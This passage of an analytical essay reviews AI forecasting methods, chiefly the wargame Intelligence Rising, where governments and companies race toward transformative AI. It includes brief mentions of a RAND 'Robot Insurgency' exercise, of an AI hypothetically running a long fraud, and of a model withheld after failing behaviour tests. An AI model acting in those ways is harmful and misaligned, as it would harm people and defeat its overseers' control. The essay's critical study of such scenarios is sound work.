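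*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi panel to decide which questions AI forecasters should work on. None of the five authors gave CSER as an affiliation, though Manheim was one of them and Gruetzemacher also worked with Avin on role-play. The organisers invited 32 experts, including two chosen for their foresight experience, and 15 replied with suggestions. They merged similar suggestions and returned the list for comment. Twelve of the 15 experts then rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

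The highest priorities included checking forecasts before all the results are in, making forecasts useful for decisions, and finding out which performance measures are useful. The panel considered statistical methods more promising than human judgement but thought the two could work well together. These priorities still look sound, given how many AI forecasts later proved too cautious. With only 12 raters, however, small differences between scores mean little, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI forecasting are likely to think such forecasting worthwhile. The organisers also influenced the result by deciding which suggestions counted as the same.

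Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed asking experts for early warning signs. The title refers to the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous air. Cremer was at Oxford and Whittlestone at Cambridge. CSER's website carries a 2020 forerunner, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, and CSER's 2024 anthology reprinted the 2021 paper.

In this method, experts list milestones in AI progress, then together draw a diagram with arrows from each milestone to the advances that depend on it. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is a canary. As an invented example, suppose the experts agree that an AI system with a reliable memory over several weeks could run a business, manage a laboratory or carry out a long fraud, while better face recognition would help only with surveillance. Memory would then be the canary, and governments should watch for it. Cremer and Whittlestone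 illustrated the method with two cases, including harm from language models.

The method has an important advantage over a survey of dates, because the experts only have to know which advances depend on which others. They could be wrong by twenty years about when a canary will appear and still be right about what will follow. But they may also be wrong about the dependencies. Avin observes that the history of AI is full of mistakes about which tasks would be easy for machines, and developers may reach a dangerous capability by a route that is not on the diagram. A warning is also of little use if the dangerous advance comes only a few months later, which is more likely as progress speeds up.

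### Who should take part?

Cremer and Whittlestone argued that people affected by AI must have a say in how governments control it. They wanted early warnings partly to give those people time to take part.

Participatory workshops bring experts and members of the public together to work through possible futures, in a structured process that grew out of corporate scenario planning. The public may know things that experts do not, such as how a hospital ward or a benefits office works in practice. People are also more likely to accept a policy if they or others like them helped to shape it. The Royal Society did something similar in a 2017 study of attitudes to machine learning, comparing an opinion poll with the views of focus groups that had talked at length with experts. A poll alone would have recorded many opinions from people who had hardly considered the technology.

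These methods are demanding because they require skilled moderators, time from busy experts, and someone to teach the other participants enough about AI to follow the discussion. How well a workshop for 30 people represents the public depends on how its organisers choose the participants, and people who can spare two days are unlikely to be typical.

Cremer and Luke Kemp, who was then at CSER, made a more radical case in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They objected that the most influential approach to existential risk mixes the study of extinction with the moral view, which few people share, that a vast, technologically advanced future matters enormously. They wanted researchers to separate the two, draw on a wider range of people and methods, and make policy recommendations more democratic.

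Unusual moral views do not make an estimate wrong, and a public vote cannot settle how likely a pandemic is, but this answers only part of the objection. Hemming and colleagues restrict the IDEA protocol to questions of fact for much the same reason, which leaves open who should decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. When the smaller group in Oxford voted on which defences were useful, its members were answering both a technical question and a question about acceptable risk, and their expertise in AI gave them no special authority on the latter.

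Another objection is that public deliberation is slow, and a government may have to act before it ends. This matters more during an emergency than in the years before one, when officials could consult the public about which principles to follow.

In most such workshops, participants explore a future as one team. Avin contrasts this with wargames, in which participants take opposing roles to find out what strategies emerge when people want different things.

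## What does the role-play game Intelligence Rising do, and what can its results show?

Intelligence Rising is a wargame about AI in which players act for governments and technology companies over an imagined decade or so. The idea dates from July 2017, when Avin visited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and joined Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page in a role-play that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, ended badly.

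For the next two years, players picked their own roles and could attempt anything they liked, which produced many different stories but made patterns hard to find. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, Avin and a wider group added fixed teams and rules. They moved the game online in April 2020, during the pandemic, and began meeting in person again in 2022. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, founded in 2022, oversees the game's development and use. OpenCharities lists Avin as one of the charity's three trustees and its income for the year to April 2025 as £306,497.

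### When role-play suits a problem

Avin and colleagues took three conditions for using role-play from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody has a good list of the parties' options, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Two more, large expected changes and conflict between the decision-makers, came from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. A race between states to build advanced AI meets all five. But these are mostly conditions under which other methods do badly, so meeting them doesn't show that role-play would do better.

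For that, Armstrong relied on experiments by Kesten Green, who used real conflicts from the past. Green asked experts in game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and students using their own judgement to pick the most likely decision from a list. Others acted out the parties and negotiated, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

| Forecasters | Correct in 2002 study (five conflicts) | Correct in 2004 study (eight conflicts) |
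|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% |
| Students using their own judgement | 27% | 32% |
| People acting out the conflict | 61% | 62% |

The 2002 figures come from *Role Play Works* and Armstrong's *Assessing Game Theory* (2002). Armstrong thought the study's design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. The later figures come from Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004). Five of the eight conflicts had appeared in earlier research, so the second result is only partly independent of the first. Still, the gap is large, and acting out the roles seems to matter. Avin and colleagues cite further work in which both experts and novices forecast badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position.

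There are good reasons to doubt that this success carries over to AI. Green's participants chose from a list of possible decisions, while Parson recommends role-play for problems where no such list exists. Green's participants also had to predict only one decision. If a role-play had an independent 61% chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, it would get the whole sequence right about 8% of the time. In a dispute over wages or territory, the outcome depends largely on the players' choices, but in a game about AI, somebody also has to decide what the machines can do.

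### One turn of the game

The four teams usually represent the governments of the United States and China and two companies, originally Alphabet and Tencent. A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (persuasion and lawmaking), hard power (military force) and cyber power.

Suppose the year in the game is 2028. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions without seeing the others' choices. According to the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one of the two must be public. The Chinese government might publicly propose a treaty on AI safety and secretly try to steal Alphabet's research, while the American government might offer visas to foreign researchers and pay for safety work. Every team also assigns all its AI "talent" to research or to products, and can keep this secret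 too.

The facilitator then resolves everything at once by rolling six-sided dice, where a 5 or 6 counts as a success. One die succeeds a third of the time, and three dice produce at least one success about 70% of the time. The Chinese team learns privately whether its theft worked, and everyone hears a public account of how the world has changed.

Teams do research to move along a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances must come before others. The online version has two branches, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Advances unlock products and capabilities. Automated propaganda, for example, adds a point of soft power. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, which has effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

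A team wins by developing this technology safely, or by holding a three-point lead in any one power or in budget for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team develops it unsafely or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Much of what happens in the game depends on the facilitator's view of the world, even though it also uses dice. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That may well be true, but it was the facilitator's belief rather than something the players discovered.

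### What the facilitators reported

The main results come from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in total. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew them from the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the written records of their own sessions and asked them to separately list their answers to three questions. He then led a discussion in which they grouped the answers into themes. Only 17 of the 43 games had written records. For the other 26, the facilitators relied largely on memory, and people tend to remember dramatic endings.

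The game's facilitators remembered races in most games. Companies competed for researchers, put most of their effort into capabilities and left safety until the end, while telling governments how important safety was. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Espionage was common from the start, and in the last turns, stealing research could let a second team catch up with the first. In around a third of the most recent games, China used force to seize Taiwan's chip factories.

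The teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Governments mostly reacted to problems that existing products had caused, and some players were still working on misinformation when companies were close to radically transformative AI. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly often broke down because somebody cheated.

Games had the best chance of ending well when players recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and then signed treaties with strict verification. National control of companies also helped when combined with international agreements. This is sensible advice, but the games are weak evidence for it. Avin and colleagues had already noticed that agreements come more easily when players are inclined to cooperate, and such players might have reached a good ending without a treaty. A die roll also usually determined whether the final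 system was safe, even when nobody had broken the treaty.

### Which patterns were built in?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies "will race ahead" unless governments regulate or plan in advance, so the companies' lead is a premise. The design left open whether government players would act in time, and these players mostly did not. But the rules made this difficult. A real government can pass a budget, negotiate a treaty and regulate an industry in the same month, while a government in the game has only two policy actions in two years to deal with its rivals, the next election and the effects of the latest products.

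Agreements are also fragile partly because of the rules. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them in secret whether it will comply or defect. Because individual teams can win the game, some are likely to defect. Similarly, the facilitators reported that China benefited from being able to nationalise its companies, but they had themselves made American nationalisation pass extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or the courts.

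The clearest case is the safety roll. Several teams often complete radically transformative AI on the last turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. As an invented example, let each system be safe with probability 0.8. With n teams, the chance that all the systems are safe is 0.8ⁿ:

- one team: 80%
- two teams: 64%
- three teams: 51%

Under this rule, disaster becomes more likely as more teams finish, which anyone can work out without playing. The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently. If the teams all used the same safety method, and it either worked for everyone or failed for everyone, the chance that every system is safe would stay at 80% however many teams finished. Sharing research could also make each system safer. If each had a 95% chance of being safe, three systems would all be safe 86% of the time, which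 is better than one system with an 80% chance. The rule also assumes that a single unsafe system is enough for catastrophe, but whether the safe ones could contain it is one of the main open questions about such a future.

The blocs look less like a product of the rules. Players for China and Tencent spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams.

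No team in these games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This result is harder to explain by the rules alone. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, because many of the players knew the dangers well. They may have felt the pressure that a real company would face, or they may have wanted to see how the story ended after four hours of play, since a catastrophe in the game had no real consequences for them.

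Real companies have recently withheld or delayed individual models for safety reasons. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said had fallen short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Each decision concerned one model in a long series, so neither refutes a pattern about the final system in a race. But they do suggest that the game omits the aftermath of a bad release. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to face customers, employees and courts afterwards, while a team in Intelligence Rising deploys its last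 system just as the session ends. A game with two-year turns also cannot easily represent a six-week delay.

### Who played and who judged

The three facilitators helped to design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote up the results. They also exchanged lessons, so they did not reach their shared conclusions independently. They report that running the games made them much more worried about an AI race leading to war. But they had ruled on how likely each attack was to happen or succeed. A facilitator who expects war will probably run games with more wars, which may strengthen that expectation.

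According to CSER, the game's purposes include making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" and teaching key lessons from AI governance research. These are reasonable aims for a training exercise, but they mean that when players come away worried about AI races and weak agreements, their worries may only reflect ideas the designers built into the game.

The players were also an unusual group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found them mainly by word of mouth, among people interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 10 games most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training for such work. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI risk very seriously. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 21 were in Britain and none was in China. Players acting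 as China usually took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States, but given who played, this mostly shows how Americans and Europeans imagine Chinese leaders. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (March 2025), Gruetzemacher drew the lesson that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and said that events were confirming it. But the game holds an American election every two turns, and the winner's policies depend on players who, by the facilitators' own account, are not good at playing both parties.

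### A good guess and a missed one

The designers made technology advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider rapid progress. Avin and colleagues acknowledged this bias in 2020 and explained it to players after every game. To the designers' surprise, the game's faster pace turned out to be closer to events than their estimates.

This is probably because most forecasters of the period underestimated the pace of AI progress, as the surveys and the 2022 tournament showed, and so did the designers. Any deliberate push towards speed would have brought the tree closer to what happened. If AI had stalled in 2021, the same push would have made the tree less accurate, and the designers would have had equally good teaching reasons for it. No player's decision set the pace of progress, so the accuracy of that pace cannot show that role-play reveals how governments and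 companies will behave.

In 2019 the designers saw talented researchers gathering at Google's DeepMind and gave the game's corporate roles to large, established companies. They missed the rise of start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which became leading competitors, although both later formed partnerships with larger firms. By March 2025, according to Axios, a typical game had teams for companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Early experiments had suggested that organisations without advanced AI research barely affected the outcome, which is a fair reason to leave them out of a four-hour game. But starting with the current leaders makes the game badly suited to discovering which companies will lead later.

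The facilitators say that players arrive fairly confident about the course of AI and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. CSER has surveyed players before and after sessions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate evaluation by Lara Mani and others. That evaluation does not appear to have come out by December 2026, so the evidence that the game teaches what its designers intend still comes mainly from their own impressions.

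### Other teams' exercises

The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises to help write the forecast *AI 2027*, which describes roughly 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The forecast has held up well so far, but this is weak evidence that the exercises helped, because nobody knows what the group would have written without them.

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, by contrast, participants face a single crisis and play the senior committee that advises the US president on national security. They discuss options prepared by their staff and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants who included senior officials.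 *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members.

These participants are closer to the people who would make the decisions, and running one crisis several times shows which responses recur with different people. But everyone is on the same side. A committee can discuss what China might do, which is much like the imagining that worked so poorly in Green's field, while in Intelligence Rising another player decides what China does.

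Facilitators could combine the two designs by starting 20 games from the same position, with separate safety rolls in half and one shared roll in the rest. They could then compare how much the teams spend on safety. If teams raced just as hard under both rules, the safety roll could not be the reason they raced.
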